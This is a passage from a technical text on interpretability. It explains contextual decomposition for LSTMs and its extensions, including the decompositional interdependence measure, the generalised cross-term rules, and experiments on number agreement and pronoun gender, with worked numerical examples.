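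Leave one out was the only competing method that could produce interaction scores. The other three score a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, so the subtraction always gives zero. Leave one out captured some of the interactions, but its scores for positive and negative negations overlapped noticeably around zero. Murdoch and colleagues concluded that it misses many negations.

Part of that gap may come from the output scale. Leave-one-out measured changes in log probability, which are tiny when the model is almost certain, whereas CD scores are in logit units. If removing a word lowers the winning class's lead from 8 logits to 6, its log probability changes by only about 0.002. For leave-one-out scores, the same subtraction also gives the second difference with its sign reversed. In the "not bad" example, removing both words lowers the output by 2, removing "not" lowers it by 5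 and removing "bad" lowers it by 3. The subtraction gives $2 - 5 - 3 = -6$, while the second difference is 6.

The negation test is also less independent of the earlier phrase tests than it looks. In a positive negation, the phrase is positive and the negated part is negative. If CD gets both signs right and gives the negation word a negative score, the interaction must be positive, because it is a positive number minus two negative ones. In a negative negation, the phrase is negative and the negated part is positive, so the interaction is negative unless the negation word has a strongly negative score. Much of the separation therefore follows from CD's ability to give phrases and their parts the right sign, which the earlier tests had already examined.

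Murdoch and colleagues compared the average CD vectors of two-part combinations, as they did for single words. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". The researchers describe this evidence as anecdotal.

### Decompositional interdependence

A language model has one logit for every word in its vocabulary, so there is no obvious single score to subtract. Saphra and Lopez applied the subtraction to the hidden state instead. They call their measure decompositional interdependence (DI):

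$$DI^t(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h^t_{A \cup B} - (h^t_A + h^t_B) \rVert_2}{\lVert h^t_{A \cup B} \rVert_2}$$

The vector $h^t_A$ is the inside part of the hidden state at step $t$ when A is in focus. Murdoch and colleagues write this part as $\beta_t$. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A and B can be single words or sets of words, provided they don't overlap.

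Computing DI takes three CD runs on the same sentence, one with A in focus, one with B and one with both. Suppose a network with two hidden units gives $h_A = (2, 1)$, $h_B = (1, 2)$ and $h_{A \cup B} = (3, 4)$. The separate contributions add up to $(3, 3)$, so the residual vector is $(0, 1)$, with length 1. The joint contribution has length 5, so DI is $1/5 = 0.2$. Saphra and Lopez did the same calculation with the 400 hidden units of their English language model.

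DI uses the hidden state at the later of the two words, or at the last word in focus if A and B are longer than one word, to limit the loss of information over time. For "asked" and "questions" in "Socrates asked the student trick questions", this is the hidden state when the LSTM reads "questions". DI therefore can't detect an interaction that develops only when the network reads later words.

In April 2020, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020) computed the same ratio from the logits that CD assigns to A, B and both together. The October version of the measure uses hidden states instead. The two scores can differ because the output layer gives some directions in the hidden state more weight than others. If the output layer ignored the second hidden unit in the example above, the residual would not affect the logits, and the April score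 would be 0 instead of 0.2.

The logit version is closer to the model's next-word prediction but doesn't match it exactly, because adding the same constant to every logit can change the lengths in the ratio without changing any probabilities. The hidden-state version also includes information that the network carries forward for later words. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

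### The residual in the one-unit LSTM

Two of the three CD runs for the one-unit LSTM are already complete. In the third, both A and B are in focus. Since there are no other words and all intercepts are zero, the inside part is the whole cell state, 0.9638, and the joint contribution is the whole hidden state, 0.3730.

| | Cell state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in focus | 0.9638 | 0.3730 |
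| A in focus | 0.2784 | 0.1056 |
| B in focus | 0.5568 | 0.2164 |
| Residual | 0.1286 | 0.0510 |

The residual in the cell state is exactly the cross-term that neither single-word run counted as inside: B's share of the forget gate times the stored value of A. In the hidden state the residual is 0.0510, so

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{0.0510}{0.3730} \approx 0.137$$

The April version gives the same value here. With only one hidden unit, the output layer multiplies the residual and the joint contribution by the same weights, which cancel.

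The distance between the words affects DI even in this simple network. If a blank word with input 0 comes between A and B, it writes nothing into memory, but the forget gate is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ at that step, so the network keeps only half of A's content. B then has less of A to preserve. The hidden residual falls to 0.0272, the joint contribution to 0.3206 and DI to about 0.085. Forgetting alone can therefore make DI decline with distance, and Saphra and Lopez compare pairs at the same distance when they relate DI to syntax.

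The residual leaves out some of the tanh's nonlinear effect on the two words. If the cross-term in the cell state were zero, A's and B's shares of the tanh would add up exactly to its value, and DI would be zero, even though the tanh of a sum is smaller than the sum of the separate tanh values. This is because CD divides that shortfall between the two words by averaging over both orders.

A third word changes this result. For example, the cell state might be the sum of 1 from A, 1 from B and 1 from the rest of the sentence, with no cross-terms. With A in focus, the tanh has an inside term of 1 and an outside term of 2, so A's share is 0.3963, and B's is the same. With both in focus, the inside term is 2 and the outside term is 1, so the joint share is 0.5987. The residual is $0.5987 - 0.7926 = -0.1939$, which gives a DI of 0.324 without any interaction at the gates.

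The general formula shows where this residual comes from. Write $a$, $b$ and $g$ for the contents of the cell state from A, B and the rest, and $\Delta(g)$ for the second difference of the tanh with $g$ present:

$$\Delta(g) = \tanh(a+b+g) - \tanh(a+g) - \tanh(b+g) + \tanh(g)$$

If there are no cross-terms, the residual before multiplication by the output gate is $\tfrac{1}{2}[\Delta(0) - \Delta(g)]$. It measures how much the rest of the sentence changes the interaction of A and B inside the tanh, and it is zero when $g = 0$. So in longer sentences, DI combines effects at the gates with an effect of the surrounding words.

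Saphra and Lopez knew that context can affect the result. They found that the inside and outside parts added up to the logits with a mean relative error below $10^{-5}$, but noted that this check doesn't test how credit is divided between the words in focus and their interactions with other words, a division that DI depends on. In her doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, Saphra (2021) considered using Jin and colleagues' sampling variant of CD but expected it to obscure some of the effects that the DI experiments were meant to observe, including changes in attribution on unfamiliar data.

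### Direction, scale and cost

DI is symmetric because exchanging A and B doesn't change the formula. In the one-unit LSTM, however, the interaction has a direction. B holds the forget gate open and so preserves the content from A, while A has no effect on how the network processes B. DI gives the pair a single value, 0.137, which doesn't show which word acted on the other.

DI also has no sign. If the invented CD scores for "not bad" and "not good" were hidden contributions with one entry each, the residuals would be 6 and −4. Dividing their absolute values by the size of the joint contribution, which is 2 in both cases, gives DI values of 3 and 2. Both are positive, whereas the score of Murdoch and colleagues distinguishes these two kinds of negation by sign. With hundreds of hidden units, the residual is a vector that has a direction instead of a single sign, and DI discards that direction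 by taking the vector's length.

Saphra and Lopez divide by the joint contribution to control for the magnitude of the representation. Without this step, a pair with large contributions could have a large residual just because of their scale. If all three contributions double, DI stays the same. A high DI therefore means that the interaction is large relative to the pair's joint contribution, but the pair may still have little influence on the network's state.

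The division makes DI unstable when the joint contribution is small. Suppose "not bad" scored 0.1 instead of 2. The residual would fall from 6 to 4.1, but DI would rise from 3 to 41. If the joint contribution were exactly zero, DI would be undefined. Saphra and Lopez report mean DI over many word pairs, and a few pairs with very small denominators can raise the mean. Reporting the median, or the residual and the joint length separately, would show whether this had happened.

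In a related score for models including transformers, Singhvi and colleagues use a larger denominator, the length of the model's output for the full, unaltered input. They describe this scaling as similar to that of Saphra and Lopez, but it measures how much the interaction matters to the whole output rather than to the pair's own contribution. It also doesn't become unstable just because the pair contributes little. If a pair has a residual of 0.05 and a joint contribution of 0.1 in a sentence whose full output has length 2, dividing by the pair's contribution gives 0.5, while dividing by the length of the full output gives 0.025.

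DI requires no additional training, but scoring every pair in a sentence takes a lot of computation. A sentence of $T$ words has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair requires its own joint run. The $T$ single-word runs can be reused for all pairs, since each run yields a contribution at every time step. The total is $T(T+1)/2$ runs, which is 210 for a sentence of 20 words and 12,880 for a text of 160 words, about the average length of a Yelp review. Each run also takes longer on a longer text, so the total computation grows roughly with the cube of the length.

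### Independence and shared information

Saphra and Lopez compare DI to probabilistic independence. Two random variables X and Y are independent if $P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y)$ for all their values. By analogy, Saphra and Lopez call the meanings of A and B independent if $h_{A \cup B} = h_A + h_B$. In both cases, independence means that the joint quantity can be computed from the separate ones. Taking logarithms makes the resemblance closer, because the product becomes a sum: $\log P(X,Y) = \log P(X) + \log P(Y)$.

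However, a DI of zero describes two particular words in one sentence, whereas statistical independence is a property of a whole distribution. The joint distribution also determines $P(X)$, which is found by summing $P(X,Y)$ over all values of Y. In CD, $h_A$ comes from a separate run and depends on the rules for sorting cross-terms, so a different rule could make the same two words "independent" without any change to the network.

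The October paper adds a second analogy, the information quality ratio (IQR), for which it cites Jetka, Nienałtowski and colleagues (2019), in *Information-theoretic analysis of multivariate single-cell signaling responses*, a work on how cells encode stimuli:

$$IQR(A,B) = \frac{H(A,B) - H(A \mid B) - H(B \mid A)}{H(A,B)}$$

$H(A,B)$ is the joint entropy of two random variables, which measures their total uncertainty. $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. The numerator is the mutual information, the amount of information each variable gives about the other. Like DI, the IQR subtracts two separate quantities from a joint one and divides the result by the joint one. The analogy also holds if the separate entropies $H(A)$ and $H(B)$ replace the conditional ones, because the numerator is then the negative of the mutual information, and DI ignores signs.

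DI resembles the IQR more in form than in interpretation. The IQR always lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means that each variable completely determines the other. DI has no upper limit (it is 3 for "not bad"), and a DI of 1 can arise in two opposite ways. If A and B contribute nothing separately but something together, the residual equals the joint contribution. If each alone contributes exactly as much as both together, the residual is minus the joint contribution. Only the second case resembles shared information, and mutual information between two variables has no counterpart to the first. It is therefore safer to read DI as a relative deviation from additivity than as an amount of information exchanged between words.

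### "Slice of cake" and "piece of cake"

Saphra and Lopez explain what DI should detect by comparing "slice of cake" with the idiom "piece of cake", meaning an easy task. Only the first phrase's meaning follows from its words. In April they wrote that the idiom's words have higher interdependence, and in October they added "likely". Neither version tests this claim. The October paper leaves idioms to future work, and Saphra's thesis again lists multiword expressions as a possible next step. Singhvi and colleagues later measured them, but in transformers and with a different score.

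The comparison is difficult because "piece of cake" can also be literal. An LSTM processes text from left to right, and DI uses the hidden state at "cake". If a sentence begins with "A piece of cake", DI is therefore the same whether the next words are "fell on the floor" or "is what they call this exam". Only earlier words can make DI differ between the two meanings, as in "The exam was a piece of cake".

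A literal phrase shouldn't have a DI of zero. Saphra and Lopez expect the meaning of "cake" to depend on "slice", which helps to identify "cake" as a noun and suggests that it is concrete. The prediction is therefore that idioms have a higher DI than literal phrases, but differences in phrase frequency could also produce this result. In their experiments on artificial data, phrase frequency and predictability strongly affected DI. If "piece of cake" is more common in the training text than "slice of cake", its higher DI might reflect a memorised sequence of words rather than an idiomatic meaning. A fair test would match the phrases for frequency and also compare literal and idiomatic uses of the same words.

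The DI value of a three-word idiom also depends on which words are assigned to A and B. If A is "piece" and B is "cake", then "of" is outside the focus, and in all three runs, CD excludes any effect at the gates that also depends on "of". If A is "piece of" and B is "cake", the joint run includes such effects, but DI doesn't count the interaction between "piece" and "of", because it is already part of A's contribution.

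Saphra and Lopez also changed their view of how DI relates to composition. In April they wrote that a model that builds meaning without hierarchy could simply add up word meanings, which would make DI zero. In October they wrote that such a model might have to memorise each word, which would break the assumption that words contribute independently and produce a high DI. Both are possible, since a network can ignore word order and add up its inputs, or store whole sequences as units. We can't tell from a single DI value which kind of structure the network has learned. That requires comparing many pairs whose grammatical relations are known.

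## Which interactions count as part of a word's contribution

DI measures what CD leaves out of two words' separate contributions, so it depends on how CD sorts the products inside the LSTM. Murdoch and colleagues use the convention that every product involving an outside word goes in the outside part. If word B keeps a gate open and so preserves content from word A, the preserved amount exists only because both words are present, and the LSTM's equations don't determine which word should get the credit.

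### A subject and its verb

Subject-verb agreement illustrates a problem with this convention. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject "boys" determines that the verb is "greet" and not "greets". The model has to remember that "boys" is plural while it reads "near the car" and use this information only when a verb is due, and the words in between control that timing. Jumelet and colleagues argue that the original rule therefore discards relevant information, because it assigns these words' effect on preserving or releasing the grammatical number of "boys" to the outside part, although the information came from "boys".

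For illustration, suppose one unit of the network stores the plural at "boys", and its forget gate is 0.95 at each of the next three words, with 0.73 coming from the intercept and 0.22 from the words being read. After "car", the unit still holds $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the plural signal, but CD attributes only $0.73^3 \approx 39\%$ to "boys". The longer the gap between subject and verb, the larger the share of the remaining signal that CD assigns to the outside part.

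### The generalised rule

In 2019, Jumelet and colleagues proposed generalised contextual decomposition, which lets the user choose which products belong to the inside part. Because they merge the current word with the inside or outside term before splitting a gate, each gate has three shares instead of four. Multiplying the forget gate's three shares by the two parts of the old memory gives 6 products. Multiplying the input gate's three shares by the candidate's three shares gives 9 more, for a total of 15.

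The table shows which of the 15 cross-terms count toward the inside part. "Original" marks the five that Murdoch and colleagues include, and "added" marks those that Jumelet and colleagues also include in their main setting. The gate is the forget gate in the two memory columns and the input gate in the other three.

| Gate share | Memory: inside | Memory: outside | Candidate: inside | Candidate: outside | Candidate: intercept |
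|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside** | original | – | original | – | original |
| **Outside** | added | – | added | – | – |
| **Intercept** | original | – | original | – | added if the current word is in focus |

In two of the added terms, an outside word gates content that came from the words in focus. When a word in focus gates content from outside, the interaction stays in the outside part. In both cases, credit goes to the words that supplied the content rather than those that gated it. Jumelet and colleagues took this idea from a 2017 version of layer-wise relevance propagation for LSTMs, a method that passes an output score backwards through the network to the input words and sends none of it into the gates.

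The new rule simplifies the recursion. All three shares of the forget gate now multiply the inside memory, and they add up to the gate itself, so there is no need to split it:

$$\beta^c_t = f_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i_t \odot L^g_{\text{in}} + L^i_{\text{in}} \odot L^g_b + \mathbf{1}_t \, L^i_b \odot L^g_b$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}_t$ is 1 if the current word is in focus and 0 otherwise. The inside memory now shrinks at the same rate as the real memory, and "boys" keeps the full 86% of its signal.

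The generalised rule suits agreement better than negation. When "not" changes how much of "bad" the network writes into memory, the generalised rule credits the change to "bad", the source of the content. The original rule credits it to neither word, so the change can show up as an interaction. The generalised rule is therefore better for tracing where a verb's number came from, while the original rule comes closer to measuring what a word contributes without help from its neighbours.

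The third added term is the product of the input gate's and the candidate's intercept shares. Murdoch and colleagues always put it in the outside part. Jumelet and colleagues put it in the inside part when the current word is in focus, a rule they credit to *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018). One argument for this rule is that the network adds this constant to memory once for every word it reads, so each copy can be attributed to the word being read.

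Singh and colleagues also extended CD to image classifiers, where a layer adds its intercept directly to a weighted sum. They divide the intercept $b$ in proportion to the size of the two parts. If the weighted sums are $u$ for the inside part and $v$ for the outside part, the new inside part is

$$u + b\,\frac{|u|}{|u| + |v|}$$

A more direct extension of the LSTM rules had performed poorly on deep image networks. Splitting the intercept visibly reduced the noise in their heat maps but made little difference on smaller models.

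### Number agreement

Jumelet and colleagues tested their method on a published language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia text. The test sentences came from templates, some with a second noun or a name between subject and verb. The full model is correct if it gives the right verb form a higher score than the wrong one. The researchers then repeated the comparison with only one inside part at a time, in three settings:

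- **Subject only** uses the subject's contribution under the generalised rule.
- **Intercepts only** treats every word as outside and counts the gate intercepts and the network's initial state as inside. Words can still gate this content.
- **Subject without intercepts** drops every product that involves a gate intercept from the subject's contribution.

If the model bases its choice on the subject alone, removing everything else should raise accuracy, because it also removes distractions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an example for each template:

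| Sentence type | Full model | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| The boys greet | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
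| The boy near Pat greets | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 76.2 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

As expected, a plural subject alone selects the plural verb almost every time, even where a singular name had lowered the full model's accuracy to 68.9%. The intercepts alone nearly always select the singular. Jumelet and colleagues call this pattern default reasoning, meaning that the model predicts a singular verb unless there is evidence for a plural. Average contributions to the verb's logit fit this account: the subject contributed most to plural verbs, while words with no grammatical number also contributed strongly to singular verbs.

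The singular default is in the gates and doesn't come from word frequency. The plural verbs in the test occurred more than five times as often in the training corpus as the singular ones, so the output layer's intercept, which the model adds to the logits regardless of the sentence, is higher on average for plural verbs. The singular default works against this intercept.

That output intercept complicates the results for singular subjects. Every accuracy in the table includes the full output intercept, even where only part of the hidden state remains to offset it. Removing it raises the subject's accuracy in "The boy near the car greets" from 93.0% to 99.7%, above the full model's 99.2%. Jumelet and colleagues had interpreted the drop from 99.2% to 93.0% as confirmation that the model uses information from outside the subject, but the output intercept explains the drop just as well for this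 template. "The boy greets" supports their interpretation better, since its subject reaches only 91.3% without the output intercept, compared with 100% for the full model.

The experiments also don't test the argument that motivated the new rule. The results have no column for the original five cross-terms, so they don't show how much accuracy the subject would lose if CD discarded its interactions with the words in between.

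### Where the intercept stands in the Shapley orders

Jumelet and colleagues initially placed each gate's intercept first, as Murdoch and colleagues had, and discovered only after peer review how much this mattered. They switched to all orders for the published figures and printed the earlier ones in an appendix. The biggest changes are in the setting without intercept interactions:

| Sentence type | Intercept first | All orders |
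|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 7.7 | 69.7 |
| The boys greet | 65.7 | 100 |
| The boy near the car greets | 14.8 | 72.7 |
| The boy near the cars greets | 14.3 | 60.5 |
| The boys near the car greet | 82.7 | 100 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 81.0 | 99.8 |

The model and the sentences are the same in both columns. A tanh with a word term of 3 and an intercept of 1 shows how the gap can arise. Its value is $\tanh(4) = 0.9993$. If the intercept comes first, it gets $\tanh(1) = 0.7616$, and the word gets only the remaining 0.2377 because the curve is already flat. Averaging over both orders gives the intercept 0.3829 and the word 0.6164. Dropping the intercept's share removes three quarters of the value in the first case and well under half in the second.

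Jumelet and colleagues say that the switch didn't qualitatively change their conclusions, and this is true of the main asymmetry. Under both methods, the intercepts alone strongly favour the singular, although for "The boys greet" they give the correct plural in 32.7% of cases with all orders and 7.3% with the intercept first. Singular subjects also depend more on intercept interactions than plural subjects do under both methods.

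However, the paper still states that the model strongly prefers plural verbs without intercept interactions, which was true with the intercept first but isn't with all orders. With the intercept first, singular subjects led to the correct verb in only 8% to 15% of cases. With all orders, they do so in 61% to 76%, or 84% to 91% without the output intercept, so the subject itself usually favours the singular. For "The boy greets", removing the intercept interactions lowers the subject's accuracy from 100% to 7.7% with the intercept first, and from 73.3% to 69.7% with all orders. That would mean a singular subject contributes almost nothing without the intercepts in the first case, but hardly depends on them in the second.

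Neither choice of orders is simply correct. Jumelet and colleagues object that an intercept in first place gets the same share however large the other terms are. But the intercept is always present in a gate, so placing it first treats it as a fixed background and divides only what the words add. Using all orders includes situations that can't occur in the network, in which the words are present and the intercept isn't. A study of word contributions therefore has good reason to place the intercept first, while a study of how much the intercepts matter compared with the words should report both versions. The researchers' software library, diagnnose, helps keep the issue visible by storing the contribution of the model's bias terms separately from that of each input word.

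### "He" and "she"

The second experiment concerned pronouns. In "The father likes the woman, because", the next word can be "he" or "she", so the prediction alone doesn't show whether the model has linked the pronoun to the right person. The researchers generated 500 sentences for each combination of subject and object gender, first using clearly gendered words such as "king" and "bride". The table gives the percentage of sentences in which "he" scores higher than "she". Figures in parentheses exclude the output intercept.

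| Subject, object | Full model | Subject only | Object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 100 (93.2) | 100 (97.8) |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 100 (86.4) | 47.2 (0.8) |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 (0.6) | 100 (97.2) |
| Female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 (0.8) | 88.8 (1.2) |

The figures in parentheses show that the model links pronouns to gender. Female nouns almost always favour "she", and male nouns favour "he". The output intercept hides this for female nouns because it is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which multiplies the odds of "he" by about five. When both nouns are female, the subject's contribution alone usually can't offset this difference, but the full model chooses "she" in nearly 99% of cases.

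The gate intercepts also favour "he". On their own they select it in every sentence, and without the output intercept they still select it in 92% to 98% of sentences. Masculine is therefore the default for pronouns, as singular is for verbs. But for pronouns the default is also the more common form, since "he" occurs nearly four times as often as "she" in the training data. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that frequency doesn't directly determine the default.

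They repeated the test with job titles that are masculine or feminine only by stereotype, such as "doctor" and "nurse". When both titles were stereotypically female, the full model still preferred "he" in 84.6% of sentences. The subject's contribution alone favored "he" in 75.6%, even without the output intercept, so the male preference did not come only from the output layer. The position of the gate intercepts in the Shapley orders had less effect for pronouns, changing the subject and object scores by at most 27 percentage points, compared with 62 for "The boy greets".

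### Agreement in other models

The default may not be a general property of LSTMs. Jumelet and colleagues report similar results for a second English model, but Kersten, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, found a different pattern. They trained new models on English and Dutch Wikipedia text. Some were LSTMs of the same size, and others were SHA-RNNs, which combine an LSTM with a single attention layer. Using generalised CD, they counted how often the subject contributed more to the correct verb form than to the wrong one.

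| Model, simple sentences | Singular: accuracy | Singular: subject favours correct verb | Plural: accuracy | Plural: subject favours correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English LSTM | 92.7 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 35.7 |
| English SHA-RNN | 94.0 | 93.3 | 99.3 | 11.7 |
| Dutch LSTM | 99.2 | 65.4 | 94.4 | 58.6 |
| Dutch SHA-RNN | 92.1 | 77.8 | 94.0 | 25.9 |

Kersten and colleagues compare the low scores for plural subjects to the default reasoning of the 2019 model, but the resemblance is only partial. In the 2019 model, plural subjects favoured the plural verb in every simple sentence, and singular subjects were less reliable. In the new English models, plural subjects favour the singular verb, yet the models still choose the plural. The models' accuracy shows no matching preference for the singular, and Kersten and colleagues do not identify the cause.

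If a plural subject's contribution favours "greets" in most sentences where the model correctly predicts "greet", the correct prediction must come from the outside part or the intercepts. The network may still use the subject, but through products that the chosen rule does not count as part of the subject's contribution. In that case, a word's CD score is weak evidence of whether the model used that word.

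### What the choice does to a pair score

We can work out how the sorting of a product changes the interaction score. Let $a$ and $b$ be the contributions of A and B without the other's help, and let $X$ be a cross-term that needs both words. When both are in focus, $X$ is in the inside part under any of these rules. Let $p$ be the fraction of $X$ that counts as inside when only A is in focus, and $q$ the fraction when only B is. The residual is then

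$$(a + b + X) - (a + pX) - (b + qX) = (1 - p - q)\,X$$

In the one-unit LSTM, $X$ is the 0.1286 of A's content that survives because B holds the forget gate open. The four simplest choices give:

| Who gets $X$ | A's cell contribution | B's cell contribution | Cell residual | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (original rule) | 0.2784 | 0.5568 | 0.1286 | 0.137 |
| A (generalised rule) | 0.4070 | 0.5568 | 0 | 0 |
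| B | 0.2784 | 0.6854 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.4070 | 0.6854 | −0.1286 | 0.137 |

The generalised rule gives $X$ to A because A is the source of the content, so the interaction disappears from the score even though the network hasn't changed. The same happens whenever the two words' fractions add up to 1, including an equal split, which is the efficiency problem seen with Shapley values.

Giving $X$ to both words counts it twice, so the residual has the same size but the opposite sign. Leave-one-out attribution does this because removing either word destroys the joint effect. DI has no sign, so it can't show the difference.

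The generalised rule is therefore a poor basis for DI. Under that rule, the residual no longer includes products between the forget gate and the memory or between the input gate and the candidate's word shares, and these are the interactions that CD was designed to expose. Saphra and Lopez mention other allocations but keep the original one, which is the right choice for their purpose. With that choice, a DI value can't show whether a word's contribution includes its effect on other words, because the measure excludes that effect by definition.

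The intercept's position in the order also affects pair scores. In the earlier example, where a forget gate receives 1 from a word and 1 from its intercept, the word's share was 0.1497 with the intercept first. Averaged over all orders, it was 0.1904 if the intercept is also assigned the constant 0.5. If that word is B, its share is the fraction of A's stored content that ends up in the residual, so averaging over all orders makes the residual 27% larger.

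Averaging over all orders can produce a residual even where there are no products. In the earlier tanh with three terms of 1, suppose the terms come from A, B and the intercept. The separate shares of A and B add up to 0.6634, but their merged term gets 0.5987, which leaves a residual of about −0.065. With the intercept first, A and B get 0.1167 each and 0.2335 together, so the residual is zero apart from rounding. This is another reason to place the intercept first for pair scores.

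Splitting an intercept in proportion to the size of each contribution, as Singh and colleagues do in image networks, can create an interaction in a layer that only adds up its inputs. Suppose A contributes 3, B contributes −1, the rest contributes 2 and the intercept is 2. A alone gets three quarters of the intercept, for a total of 4.5. B alone gets a sixth of it, for a total of −0.667. Together they contribute 2 and get half of the intercept, for a total of 3. The residual, $3 - 4.5 + 0.667 = -0.833$, counts as an interaction between A and B.

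The placement of the product of two intercepts can also change the pair score. If the product always goes outside the words' contribution, it never enters the score. If it goes inside only at the words in focus, A's copy appears once in A's run and once in the joint run, B's copy appears once in B's run and once in the joint run, and both cancel. But if it goes inside at every word in all three runs, it is added once and subtracted twice. If these constants total $K$, the residual in the cell state becomes $X - K$, and $K$ can grow large in a long sentence.

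This could affect the published DI values. In their appendix, Saphra and Lopez add the intercept's share to the inside component of the input gate. If their code splits the candidate in the same way and multiplies the two inside components, every run includes the product of the intercepts, whichever words are in focus. The appendix shows the split only for the input gate, so the formulas aren't enough to tell whether this happens. Running CD with no words in focus would settle it. The inside part should be zero, and if it isn't, DI subtracts that value once too often.

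## What the measure assumes about the network

Besides a rule for sorting cross-terms, computing a DI score with CD requires the network's weights, its gate values at every word, and a way to split each operation that leads from the word embeddings to the output. CD therefore doesn't work on models that researchers can only query for predictions, and each new network design needs new equations.

### Splitting every operation

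The equations are complete for a one-layer LSTM, and Saphra and Lopez used a single layer to match the set-up of Murdoch and colleagues. A second layer is harder to handle because its gates receive the first layer's hidden state, which already has an inside and an outside part, instead of a single word. If all the terms stayed separate, a gate would have five terms, which can be ordered in 120 ways instead of 24.

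The first layer still sends an inside part to the second layer after the words in focus have passed, so the second layer keeps receiving content from them at later words. Cross-terms that the first layer assigned to the outside part enter the second layer as outside content. A DI score from the top layer would therefore combine the interactions of both layers without showing which layer they came from.

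The network's initial states can also matter. Jumelet and colleagues started their network from the states it reaches after a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, rather than from zeros, because this gave better results. In their main setting these states belong to the outside part, so even a two-word text has a third contributor, which can change the shares of both words.

Transformers need different rules because they have attention in place of gates and a running memory. At each position, an attention head computes a query, and it computes a key and a value for every position that it can attend to. The softmax of the products of query and keys gives the attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, compute the inside part of this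 output as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\beta_{\text{scores}} &= \beta_{\text{key}}^{\top}\,\beta_{\text{query}} / \sqrt{d_k} \\
\beta_{\text{weights}} &= \operatorname{softmax}(\beta_{\text{scores}}) \\
\beta_{\text{out}} &= \beta_{\text{weights}}\,\beta_{\text{value}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the outside part at each stage is the real value minus the inside part. As in the original LSTM rules, the product of an inside part and an outside part counts as outside. However, the inside part of the softmax is the softmax of the inside scores, without a Shapley average.

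In the first layer, these equations can give the word in focus a weight that doesn't depend on the real attention. Suppose one word is in focus, and a head at another position can attend to four positions, including that word's. The query comes from a word outside the focus, so the query's inside part is zero. All four inside scores are therefore zero, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.25. The inside part of the head's output then receives a quarter of the focus word's value vector, whether the real attention weight is 0.9 or 0.01. This in effect makes uniform attention a baseline. A DI score computed with these rules would partly measure how far the real attention departs from uniform, so it wouldn't be comparable with a score from an LSTM.

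Hsu and colleagues used the rules to find circuits, which are small sets of model components that carry out a particular task, rather than to score word pairs. They usually start with an attention head's output, treating the head's average output as the outside part and the deviation from that average as the inside part. The average is again a baseline, so the result depends on which texts are averaged over. On three standard tasks, the method recovered the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It took seconds, whereas an established method often took hours. The match with earlier work is good evidence that the rules can find important heads, but it doesn't test how they divide credit between two words.

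CD's results on transformers depend heavily on such rules. When Jin and colleagues applied CD to BERT in 2019, its word scores correlated at only 0.233 with logistic regression coefficients on SST-2, the two-class version of the movie reviews, compared with 0.623 for their LSTM. On TACRED, a dataset for recognising relations between people, places and organisations, the correlation for BERT was 0.005. They got better results for short phrases in their own variant by leaving the softmax's normalising terms undivided.

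Newer recurrent networks also need their own rules. Mamba multiplies its memory at each step by factors that depend on the current input, so the original sorting rule has a natural counterpart that assigns memory to the outside part when an outside word preserves it. xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, has exponential gates and divides its memory by a running normaliser to which every word contributes. A CD rule would have to specify whether a word gets credit for changing this normaliser, and the softmax in a transformer poses the same problem.

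### Outside words still affect the inside part

Murdoch and colleagues describe the inside part as the contribution that comes "solely" from the phrase being studied. In the one-unit LSTM, this holds for the cell state but not for the hidden state. If a blank word with input 0 replaces B, the inside part of the cell state for A is 0.2784, the same as with B. But A's contribution to the hidden state is 0.1357 with the blank and 0.1056 with B, which is 22% lower. If B enters as 3 instead of 1, A's contribution falls to 0.0847. Both words pass through the same tanh, and B uses part of the tanh's range, so A's average contribution shrinks.

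Outside words can also affect the contribution through the undivided output gate. Jumelet and colleagues prevent this by splitting that gate as well and keeping only the shares of the words in focus and the intercept. In the earlier example where B raises the output gate to 0.7311, A's contribution would then stay at 0.1056 instead of rising to 0.1544. But the dependence through the tanh would remain.

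As Saphra and Lopez acknowledge, their check that the two parts add up to the network's output can't detect this dependence. The outside part is defined as the remainder, so in the one-unit LSTM we could credit A with 0.1056, 0.1357 or any other number, and the two parts would still add up to 0.3730.

Jin and colleagues explain that subtracting CD scores doesn't give the second difference, even though the formula looks the same, because A's CD score depends on B. In the second difference, A's separate contribution to a set of words $S$ is $v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S)$, which doesn't depend on B.

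The difference can even reverse the sign. In the one-unit LSTM, A contributes 0.1357 if B is blank, and B contributes 0.2528 if A is blank. Subtracting both from the joint contribution gives

$$0.3730 - 0.1357 - 0.2528 = -0.0155$$

whereas CD gives a residual of +0.0510. Two opposite effects are at work. B preserves some of A's content, which adds 0.0314 to the hidden state, but the flattening of the tanh costs 0.0469. The CD residual comes out positive because the separate shares have already absorbed the flattening.

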